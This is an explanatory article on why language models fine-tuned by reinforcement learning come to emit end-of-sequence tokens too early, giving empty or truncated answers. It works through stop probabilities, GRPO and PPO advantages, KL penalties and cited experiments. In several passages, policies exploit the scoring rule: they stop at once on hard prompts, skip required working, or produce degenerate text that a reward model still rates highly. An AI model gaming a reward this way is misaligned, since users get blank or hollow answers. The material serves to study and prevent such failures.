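# Premature end-of-sequence tokens in language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

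## How a language model ends its answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary also includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which stands for no text, and the answer ends when the model emits it. After reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights based on scores for its own answers, some models emit the EOS token immediately or after a word or two. Published reports more often describe a milder, related problem, in which answers shrink to some tens of tokens.

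Inside the software, tokens are whole numbers. A very short answer from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can look like this:

15496, 995, 50256, 50256, 50256, 50256, 50256

Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model's page in the documentation of a widely used software library, gives 15496 and 995 as the code for "Hello world" and 50256 as the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A stored answer of "Hello world" might therefore be 15496, 995, 50256, 50256. The first 50256 ends the completion, which is everything the model generates in reply to a prompt, including the EOS token. The second is padding, since programs process completions in batches of equal length and often use the EOS token to fill out the shorter ones. The example code on the same page removes special tokens when it turns numbers back into text, so a user would see only "Hello world". If the model had generated 50256 first, the user would see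 nothing.

### The stop probability

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, numbered from zero, and the EOS token is simply the last of them. At every position the network computes a score for each entry and converts the scores into probabilities. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, write the conversion, known as a softmax, as

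π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)) / Σ exp(q(s, a′))

where s is the text so far, a is a candidate for the next token, q is the score, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The EOS token gets a share at every position, including the first one and the middle of a word. That share is the stop probability. No separate part of the network judges whether the answer is complete. And because the shares add up to one, whatever raises the stop probability takes probability away from the tokens that would have continued the text.

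Chat models often have more than one EOS token. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's model family, describes one special token that closes a document in the training text and another that closes a turn in a conversation. Qwen's tokenizer file numbers them 151643 and 151645. The software described in Hugging Face's *Generation* accepts a list of EOS tokens for this reason. It compares the newest token with the list, and any match ends the completion, according to *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from the third-party toolkit Forgather. The guide lists both Qwen tokens for the Qwen 3 chat models and three tokens for Meta's Llama 3 instruct models. For these models, the stop probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens on the list.

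A completion can also fail to end. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) treats a sequence with no EOS token as infinitely long. In practice, a limit on the number of new tokens cuts such a sequence off, so the output has no EOS token.

### From stop probabilities to lengths

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a sequence as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses the same product over the vocabulary plus the EOS token, so the last factor is always a stop probability. The probability of the sample above has three factors: the probability of "Hello", the probability of "world" after "Hello", and the stop probability after "Hello world".

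For the length alone, the choice of words does not matter, only whether generation stops or goes on at each position. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the chance of stopping at positions one, two and three, among completions that get that far. The probability that a completion has length n, counting the EOS token, is then

P(length = n) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ₋₁) × sₙ

An empty completion has length one, so the share of empty completions is just s₁.

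If the stop probability is 0.01 at every position, the mean length is 1/0.01, or 100 tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token. Lengths vary widely around that mean. Half of the completions end within 69 tokens, about 3% (1 − 0.99³) end within three, and 1% are empty. In a batch of 64 samples, the chance of at least one completion of three tokens or fewer is about 85%. A few short samples in a training log therefore don't show that training has changed how often the model stops early. Showing that requires comparing the rate of short completions with the rate before training.

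Mean length is a poor substitute for that rate. Here are three imaginary models:

| Stop probability | Mean length | Empty | Three tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every position | 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.03 at every position | 33 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.30 at the first position, 0.01 after it | 71 | 30% | 31% |

A drop from the first row to the second during training would be a length collapse, meaning a sharp and lasting fall in completion length, but nearly all of the answers would still contain text. In the third row, the mean has fallen by less than a third, but nearly one in three users gets a blank screen. Someone watching only a graph of mean length would therefore worry about the second model instead of the third.

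The numbers in the third row are plausible. In *TRL*, a Hugging Face forum thread named after a library for fine-tuning language models, a user reported that almost 30% of the outputs on a held-out test set were empty after fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model. The user appears to have trained the model to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning. If the software worked correctly and sampled from the model's own distribution, the average stop probability at the first position was close to 0.3.

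Real stop probabilities are far from constant. They should be tiny in mid-sentence and large after a finished answer, and they may also depend on position. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) offers some evidence that position matters. On three tasks, it compared networks trained to predict the EOS token with otherwise identical networks trained without it. The internal states of the networks trained with the token tracked how much text they had generated, and those networks did worse at lengths beyond their training data. The experiments predate current chat models, so they give reason to doubt that stop probabilities are constant, but they don't measure today's systems.

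The length formula also depends on the software sampling tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. When sampling is off, Hugging Face's library uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token each time. If the stop token has a probability of 0.30 at the first position, greedy decoding never produces an empty completion on a prompt where another token has 0.40, and always produces one on a prompt where every other token has less than 0.30.

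### Reinforcement learning on completions

A model first learns where to stop by imitating example texts, including where they end. Reinforcement learning replaces the example text with a score. In the loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model being trained, called the policy, generates completions for a set of prompts. A scorer assigns each completion a number, the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights, and the policy generates new completions for the next round. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements of which of two completions is better, or a program that checks the completion against a known answer. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

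What drives the adjustment is the advantage: how much better a completion, or a single token, scored than a baseline expectation. Say the policy generates four completions to one prompt, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With the average, 0.25, as the baseline, the advantages are 0.75 for the good completion and −0.25 for each of the others. The change to the weights θ follows the rule

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | text before it)

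The right-hand factor is the direction that makes the sampled token more probable, and the advantage A sets the size and sign of the step. The token becomes more likely after the same text if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The EOS token is one of the sampled tokens, so its probability changes by the same rule as any other token's. When all four completions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

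Two algorithms recur in the literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the future reward at each position and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also clips the objective to limit how much one round of updates can change the probability of any token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the additional network and instead samples a group of completions for the same prompt. Every token in a completion gets the same advantage, which is the completion's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

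Training on the reward alone can carry the policy a long way from sensible text. The usual restraint is a reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, together with a KL penalty, a charge for diverging from it (the letters stand for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give the combined reward for a completion y to a prompt x as

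R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score and the coefficient β sets the price of drift. An empty completion makes the arithmetic easy, because it consists of a single token. If the policy's stop probability at the first position has risen from 0.01 to 0.30, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3.4, and with β at 0.05 the empty completion pays a charge of 0.17. Whether that deters anything depends on the size of the rewards on offer. Lambert also notes that many set-ups for training reasoning models have switched the KL penalty off entirely, in which case the charge is zero.

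In the PPO set-up that Ahmadian and colleagues describe, only the EOS token receives the reward model's score, and every other token receives only its part of the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues describe the same arrangement, except that the scorer also runs when the completion reaches its token limit. In both set-ups, a correct first step in a calculation earns nothing until the completion ends, and then only through its effect on the final score.

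The reward at the EOS token is a score for the whole completion, not a bonus for stopping, and it can be zero or negative. Lambert reports that virtually all implementations for learning from human feedback on text apply no discount to later rewards, so a score of 1 after ten tokens is worth the same as a score of 1 after a thousand. Reinforcement learning in other fields often does apply a discount. At 1% per step, a reward 100 steps away would count for only about 37% of its value, which would favour reaching it in fewer steps. The basic scheme for text also has no penalty for ending a completion at the first position, apart from a low score for an empty text and whatever KL penalty remains.

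### Four kinds of short completion

Token counts alone cannot show whether a short completion is a fault, for example, when the prompt is "A pen costs 3 dollars. What do 14 pens cost? Show your working."

An empty completion contains only the EOS token, and it fails on practically any prompt. In the forum user's data, the correct outputs were often only a few words long (one was "policy for late submission"), but an empty completion was still wrong.

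A one-word completion, such as "Sure" or "The", contains text but no answer. It may still be more than one token long, as many words are; Qwen's documentation splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". "Near-empty completion" is a wider term that covers no text, a single symbol, one word or a short stock phrase. Completions with a little text are worth separating from strictly empty ones because they require a high stop probability at the second or third position, while the stop probability at the first may be normal.

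An answer without its reasoning would be "42". A program that checks only the final number would give this correct answer full marks, even though it fails the prompt, which asked for the working. Omitting the working can do more harm on harder problems, even when nobody asks to see the steps. A model generates each token from the text before it, so it can use intermediate results it has written down in the rest of the calculation. Baptista and colleagues also cite findings that written-out reasoning yields more factual responses in some settings. A policy that has learned to skip the working may do well on easy training problems and badly on difficult ones.

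If the last sentence of the prompt is changed to "Reply with the number only", the completion "42" is exactly right, even though its tokens are the same as before. A stop is therefore premature when the EOS token comes before the completion has done what the prompt asks, however many tokens that takes. Training a long-winded model to answer such prompts with a bare number improves it, even though its mean completion length may fall as steeply as in a length collapse.

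## Empty outputs in language models before reinforcement learning

Even before reinforcement learning, a language model has some chance of ending its output at the first position. In 2019 and 2020, machine translation researchers studied this chance in models trained only to imitate human translations. For many sentences, the models gave an empty output a higher probability than any real translation. The dispute over these models centered on the fact that an output can be the most probable one and still almost never appear. The models are old and small by current standards, but the same distinction applies to chat models.

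### Searching for the most probable translation

A translation program has to turn the model's probabilities into one sentence. The obvious choice is the most probable sentence, called the mode. There are too many candidates to check them all, so programs usually use a shortcut called beam search. With a beam width of ten, the software keeps the ten most probable beginnings, extends each by one token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the best one ends in the EOS token.

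The first step of this procedure compares the probability of an empty translation with those of opening words such as "The" or "In", not of finished sentences. If ten opening words are each more probable than the EOS token, the procedure drops the empty translation, even if it is more probable than every sentence that begins with those words.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the mode, the model's most probable translation. The search starts with beam search's output as the best complete translation so far. It then extends one partial translation at a time and abandons it once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so no continuation of an abandoned partial translation could be the mode.

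They ran three kinds of search on the 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English–German test set, a standard collection of news text. BLEU is an automatic score of how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

| Search | Empty outputs | Outputs that missed the mode | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0% | 73.6% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 51.8% | 0.0% | 2.1 |

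The search that found the mode, the model's most probable output, gave far worse translations than ordinary decoding. The mode was empty for more than half of the sentences, and ordinary decoding produced usable text for these only because it failed to find the mode. In three other network designs, the mode was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of the sentences, with the lowest figure from a larger, highly tuned model. Almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens had an empty mode.

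Stahlberg and Byrne then banned all translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence and reran exact search on the 73% of the test set where it was feasible. Many outputs were still far too short, with a cluster at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. The empty translation was therefore the extreme case of a general preference for short outputs. On a smaller subset, they instead forced the output to have exactly the same length as the human translation, and exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search. The model could rank translations sensibly when they were the same length, but it wrongly favored short translations over long ones.

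### How the most probable output can be rare

Stahlberg and Byrne treated the empty modes as a serious error in the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attributed much of the problem to the practice of searching for the mode, known as MAP decoding.

A model's most probable output can be unrepresentative of what it usually generates. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet its probability is about 6 in 10³⁰. Sequences with around 51 heads are individually less probable, but there are so many that one of them nearly always occurs. Similarly, suppose a model gives an empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000 and spreads the rest evenly over 100,000 good translations. The empty output is about ten times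 as probable as any single translation, but only about 1 sample in 10,000 is empty.

Eikema and Aziz measured how often translation models produce empty outputs. They trained models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples per input in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Depending on the language pair, 7.2% to 29.1% of inputs held out from training had at least one empty sample. On separate test sets, the range was 2.8% to 33.3%. Inputs with any empty samples had about 1.2 on average. Multiplying the held-out figures gives roughly one empty output per 3,000 to 12,000 samples.

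Individual translations were rare too. For 37% of the held-out inputs from English to German, all 1,000 samples were different, so an empty output that appeared once was as common as any real translation in the set. The samples' average length was reasonably close to that of human translations, whereas beam search outputs were usually shorter. Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search on their models, but thought the mode might well be empty in many cases.

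Even a perfectly trained model can have an empty output as its mode. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten bad outputs occasionally replaces a good one. If that happens in one example in a trillion, a perfectly trained model has a bad output as its mode, because the probability of a good abstract is spread over so many more outputs. For a short sentence with only 20 correct translations, the bad outputs would have to replace more than a third of the examples.

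The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that real models are free of error. Yoshida and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write the last sentence of short stories, and it gave an empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000. They considered the story data too clean to explain this, so they attributed it to model error. They guessed that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end. If so, a tendency to stop that a model learns in one stage of training can persist into the next.

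### Why translation models could stop at once

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) asked why training had not pushed the stop probability at the first position much closer to zero. They had removed every training pair with an empty side, so their English–German models were never trained on an empty translation. They measured empty outputs on 200 test sentences per translation direction using a beam width of 512, which is wide enough to find many empty outputs but is not exact search.

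One suspected cause was label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1. With smoothing set at 0.1, the target is 0.9, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.1. In German-to-English translation, smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43% to 52.5%.

For this language pair, smoothing lowered the log-probability of the EOS token at the first position from −8.94 to −9.41, or from a probability of about 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 12,000. It also lowered the human translation's average log-probability per token from −0.40 to −0.51. A 20-token translation therefore scores about −8.0 without smoothing, above the empty output's −8.94, but about −10.2 with smoothing, below the empty output's −9.41. At these averages, the empty output starts to score higher than the human translation at a length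 of about 22 tokens without smoothing and 18 with it.

This also explains why long sentences did so badly under exact search. An empty output contains one token however long the source is, while a translation's probability shrinks with every token. In a Chinese–English model, Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty output fell as source sentences got longer, but the share of sentences whose most probable output was empty still rose.

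The other suspected cause was the use of a single EOS token for outputs of every length. The network computes the token's score from its internal state at the current position and a list of numbers that represents the token. That list is the same at every position, so training that makes the token likely at many positions also raises its probability at the first, even though no training example ends there.

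To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each output length its own EOS token, 512 in all. In German-to-English translation, the log of the stop probability at the first position dropped from −9.41 to −30.7, and empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The test also exempted the new tokens from label smoothing, but switching smoothing off entirely had still left 43% of outputs empty, so the separate tokens must account for most of the improvement. The outputs still averaged only 0.74 of the length of the human translations.

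Translation models gave more probability to empty outputs when output length was harder to predict. When Shi and colleagues removed English–German training pairs with unusual length combinations, empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20%, and a stricter filter reduced them to 1%. The probability of stopping at the first position fell from roughly 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 570,000. Filtering also shrank the training set, which complicates the comparison. If the explanation carries over to chat models, they should be prone to the same problem, because they also use the same EOS tokens at every length and their replies can range from one word to a thousand.

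*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of image captioning, cites work by Kulikov and colleagues that also traced short translations to treating the EOS token like any other token. It cites an opposite case too, in which image-captioning models trained on long captions stopped too late because training had lowered the EOS token's probability.

### The starting point in instruction-tuned models

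Yoshida and colleagues made the closest available measurements for chat-style models. Using 1,000 instructions, they ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned on example replies.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
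| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

Imitating full replies thus made stopping immediately much less likely, though still possible. The probabilities in the table are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages, so sampling would produce empty outputs somewhat more often than the listed values. For Guanaco, the researchers also counted the text marker that opens the next message as an EOS token.

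The mode was more often empty for open-ended requests than for questions with one clear answer, as the argument about many good outputs predicts. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was nearly empty, containing only the placeholder "nooutput".

A brief search of preprints found no measurement of the stop probability at the first position in a current instruction-tuned model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) comes closest. It reports that, on grade-school maths problems, the most likely first token had an average probability of 99.5% in Gemma4-31B-it and 97.4% in Qwen3.6-27B. If those figures are shares of the whole vocabulary, the EOS token's average probability is at most 0.5% in Gemma and 2.6% in Qwen. These limits are thousands of times higher than Guanaco's figure, so they are too loose to give a useful estimate of the actual stop probability.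 The paper also starts counting after any formatting markers and does not report the EOS token separately.

A fine-tuned model may also produce many empty outputs before reinforcement learning. The forum user whose model returned almost 30% empty outputs had apparently done no reinforcement learning. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes under-trained models that emit their end-of-response token among the first few tokens, which leaves an empty answer after trimming. The study therefore reports a completion rate, the share of answers that contain any text, alongside accuracy on the non-empty answers. With a single overall accuracy figure, a model that leaves 30% of its answers blank and gets 80% of the others right would look the same as one that always answers and is right 56% of the time.

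### What an empty output reveals depends on the decoding

If a wide beam search or an exact search returns an empty output, the search rule may be the cause. The model's probabilities may be unchanged, and plain sampling from them may still produce ordinary text.

A search rule can't explain frequent empty outputs under plain sampling. If the probability of stopping immediately is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 samples would contain three or more empty outputs only about once in 6,500 tests. If a model had that rate before training and now produces dozens of empty outputs per thousand samples on the same prompts, its output distribution has changed, provided the software is sampling correctly.

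Common sampling settings can hide a smaller change in the rate of empty outputs. Kim and No trained at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For evaluation on maths, they used a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. These settings would almost always exclude a stop token with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming first, so evaluation can show no empty outputs while training still samples them. In 100,000 training completions, LLaMA-7B's rate would give about 11 empty ones, Alpaca's about two, and Guanaco's probably none. Reinforcement learning can make empty completions more common even if it samples only a few, provided they score better than the other answers to the same prompt.

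## How reinforcement learning raises the probability of stopping at once

On hard prompts, the policy's average answer can score so low that an empty completion does better even with a poor score.

### A single choice between stopping and going on

At the first position, the policy either emits the EOS token, with probability q, or goes on, with probability 1 − q. Let R_stop be the reward for an empty completion, and let V be the average reward of the non-empty completions the policy writes at present. The expected reward is

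J = q × R_stop + (1 − q) × V

Training changes q through the network's score for the EOS token, which we can call z. A small rise in z raises q by q(1 − q) times that amount, and the other tokens lose probability in proportion to what they had. The mix of non-empty completions stays the same, so V doesn't change, and the slope is

dJ/dz = q(1 − q) × (R_stop − V)

Training has to estimate this slope from samples. Ahmadian and colleagues favour an estimator called REINFORCE, which treats the whole completion as one action and weights it by its advantage, meaning its reward minus a baseline. An empty sample moves z by (1 − q) times its advantage, and a non-empty sample by −q times its advantage. The baseline cancels when these updates are averaged over many samples, leaving the formula above, so a better baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

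Suppose a correct answer to a maths problem earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an empty completion earns 0. If the policy answers correctly one time in five, continuing earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. R_stop − V is then +0.6, so the update raises the stop probability. This happens even though a correct answer would earn more than an empty one, because the average counts correct answers only in proportion to how often the policy currently produces them. Once the success rate passes 50%, continuing earns more than 0 on average, and the update lowers the stop probability.

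GRPO, which compares completions within a group, behaves the same way. In a group of eight with one empty completion and seven wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.875, and the empty completion's advantage is +2.65 after division by the standard deviation. If one of the seven answers is correct, the empty completion still gets +0.90, while the correct answer gets +2.33. The empty completion's advantage turns negative only if at least four of the seven are correct, which happens in about 3% of such groups at a success rate of one in five.

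The same updates that make stopping more likely also make correct answers more likely, and the outcome depends on which probability grows faster. Correct answers usually start out much more likely. If q is 1 in 10,000, only one in 1,250 groups of eight contains an empty completion. In all the other groups, the advantages sum to zero and their direct effects on z cancel, as long as the loss gives every first token the same weight. The policy may therefore exceed 50% correct before it has sampled many empty completions. The risk is greater if the problems are so hard that the success rate stays low, or if the model already stops at once often before training. At the 30% rate of empty outputs that the forum user reported, 94% of groups would contain at least one.

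The factor q(1 − q) also affects how quickly q rises. If V stays at −0.6 and each update moves z in proportion to the slope, about 90% of the updates needed to raise q from 0.01% to 50% happen before q reaches 0.1%. The last 1% of the updates raise it from 1% to 50%. Real networks share weights across positions and prompts, and common optimisers rescale small gradients, so the actual timing will differ. Still, a graph of the empty rate could look flat for most of a run and then rise suddenly.

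The same formula holds at later positions. After the word "The", R_stop is the score of the one-word completion "The", and V is the average score of the longer completions that begin with it. After 40 tokens of working, V is the average score of the policy's continuations from that point. A policy can therefore learn to stop after one word or after 40 tokens in the same way, without much change in its stop probability at the first position. This may partly explain why published cases more often concern short answers than empty ones.

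### What the KL penalty costs

In the maths example, the correct answer scores higher than the empty completion, so training would end up at the correct answer if it could try every completion often enough. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring completion. The problem is therefore worse when the scoring rule gives its highest score to an empty completion, because only the KL penalty then keeps the best policy from always stopping at once.

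With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy π* by setting the derivative of reward minus penalty to zero. This gives log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the completion y, r(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Before normalization, the reward therefore multiplies a completion's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), which is very large when the reward is positive and β is small.

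Suppose the reference model stops at once with a probability of 0.0001, the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05, and an empty completion scores 0.5 more than every other completion. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of an empty completion by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. This raises the odds from about 0.0001 to 2.2, so the best policy returns an empty completion 69% of the time.

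The share is very sensitive to the gap in reward:

| Extra reward for an empty completion | Share of empty completions at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 94% |

The penalty here is weak even for a complete collapse. A policy that always stops at once has a KL divergence of −ln(0.0001), or 9.2 nats, from this reference model (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.46, less than the 0.5 of reward that the policy gains.

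These quantities are realistic. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.05 to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Its reward models' scores had standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.9 on validation data, so a gap of 0.5 would be about a third of a standard deviation. In two runs with the smallest model, the policy drifted about 50 and 85 nats from its starting point, far more than the 9.2 nats of the collapse above. Those policies ran words together without spaces rather than producing empty summaries, and a GPT model used as a judge rated their summaries above human-written ones less than 20% of the time. But their reward after the penalty was higher than in the other runs.

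The penalty is small because it depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. Yoshida and colleagues found that empty outputs were rarest in Guanaco, an instruction-tuned model, where their typical probability was 1 in 400,000. That is 40 times rarer than in the example, but it raises the penalty for a complete collapse to empty outputs only from 0.46 to 0.64.

Raising β helps more. At a β of 0.11, an extra reward of 0.5 produces about 1% empty completions instead of 69%. But raising β also restrains every useful change in the policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, for loss of variety in general, the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

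The table also applies to the maths example as long as the policy's non-empty answers don't improve. Stopping at once then earns 0.6 more reward than continuing, and the stop probability settles at 94%. If the policy could also learn to answer correctly, the best policy under the same penalty would be correct nearly every time. The formula for the optimum is therefore little help in predicting where training ends up if the policy collapses before it has learned the task.

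### Why the collapse tends to last

When the policy stops at once 99% of the time, all eight completions in a group are empty with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. All eight then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case, because dividing by a standard deviation of zero would be undefined.

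The remaining 8% of groups don't necessarily help. Most contain a single non-empty answer, which in the maths example is wrong four times out of five. A wrong answer then gets an advantage of −2.65 while each empty completion gets +0.38, so the update pushes the policy further towards stopping. Only about one in 63 of all groups contains a correct answer.

Correcting the reward at this point reverses the direction of training but doesn't quickly undo the damage. If an empty completion now earns −1, like a wrong answer, continuing earns 0.4 more on average. But rewards differ only within groups that contain a correct answer, and those are still about one in 63. At a stop probability of 0.9999, they are about one in 6,250. It will often be easier to go back to a copy of the model saved before the collapse.

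Groups with identical rewards are also common when completion lengths are normal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates how often all answers in a group are right or all are wrong, and reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training. With groups of eight, a success rate of about 2% would produce that figure. A finer reward, such as partial credit for a correct first step, could still rank eight wrong answers, because their text usually differs. It could not rank eight empty completions, because any reward that depends only on the prompt and the text gives identical completions the same score.

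This limits the usual remedies. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including DAPO, which detects groups whose completions all receive the same reward and samples replacements for them. In a collapsed policy, this would replace 92% of the groups and keep those in which an empty completion usually scores higher than a wrong answer. The updates would carry more signal, but in the maths example it would still favour stopping. RL-ZVP, another method on the list, computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token, even when all rewards are equal. Whether this helps depends on the sign of the advantage it gives an all-empty group.

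According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when the updates no longer have any effect. *SCOPE-RL* defines a more useful measure, the share of prompts whose completions earn different rewards. A low share can also mean that the policy solves nearly every problem, so it needs to be checked alongside a count of empty completions.

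A real collapse can differ from the maths example. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was being trained to edit code in full software repositories. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Its entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. The book attributes the collapse to nearly every group earning only zero rewards, to full fine-tuning, and to a form of clipping that did not counter the falling entropy.

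Near-empty outputs and a missing reward signal occurred together in this run, but the formula for a single choice doesn't explain why. If failed edits and near-empty outputs both earn zero reward, and an occasional edit succeeds, continuing has a slightly higher expected reward than stopping, so the average update should make stopping slightly less likely. Something else must have shortened the outputs, perhaps noise from the few groups with a success or the way the loss weighted short and long completions. The book doesn't report an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities.

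### Rewards and charges for each token

So far, the reward has depended only on the finished completion. Some training schemes also give a reward for each token, and the sign of that per-token reward matters a great deal.

A per-token penalty can make stopping at once score higher than answering correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, an empty completion earns 0, and each token, including the end-of-sequence token, subtracts 0.01. A correct answer of 200 tokens then scores 1 − 2 = −1, while stopping at once scores −0.01. A per-token bonus favours longer completions instead. If each token adds 0.01, a wrong answer of 500 tokens scores −1 + 5 = 4, while a correct answer of 200 tokens scores 1 + 2 = 3.

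Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning met the same problem earlier. When an episode ends, the agent is usually modeled as entering an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it receives zero reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this makes ending the episode attractive if every further step would bring a negative reward, and unattractive if every further step would bring a positive one.

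Kostrikov and colleagues studied methods that train a policy to imitate an expert, using a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert. The policy's reward is computed from D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues report that policies trained with this third formula commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. In text generation, the equivalent would be an early EOS token.

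One of their experiments isolates the effect of the reward's sign. They replaced the discriminator with one that returned 0.5 for every step, so the policy earned the same positive reward whatever it did and learned nothing from the expert. This reward alone was enough for the policy to reach about a third of the expert's score on a simulated hopping robot, where longer survival scores better. But the always-positive formula failed completely in tests with a simulated robot arm that had to finish quickly, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

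They solved this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending the episode had its own value. The arm then quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the practical drawback that users have to add extra terminal states to the environment.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, encountered the opposite of premature stopping. They fine-tuned a base model on example answers, then used PPO to push it further in the same direction. Each token's reward was the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the base model. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, and the EOS token got no distinctive reward. The completions grew longer and longer, and their quality fell.

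Zhang and colleagues then calculated the log-ratio for the whole completion and applied it only at the EOS token. They report that this stopped the growth in length, and explain that the policy no longer had an incentive to write long completions. This explanation is incomplete. The log-ratio of a completion is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and their PPO settings didn't discount later rewards, so every completion received the same total reward before and after the change. The change altered how PPO divided credit among the tokens, which depends on the predictions of its value network. The result is good evidence that the placement of rewards can control length, but it doesn't show that per-token rewards lengthen completions only by raising the total.

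The usual PPO set-up applies the KL penalty at each token. A single sampled token can lower or raise the total penalty, but on average the penalty is never negative, so a policy that has drifted far is penalized more for a long completion. At 50 nats of drift and a β of 0.05, the average penalty is 2.5. With the reference model from the earlier example, the penalty for an empty completion is at most 0.46. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, but it can give stopping at once the higher total reward unless the reward model scores longer completions at least 2 higher. This effect is calculated, and Huang and colleagues did not observe it in their two runs with high drift.

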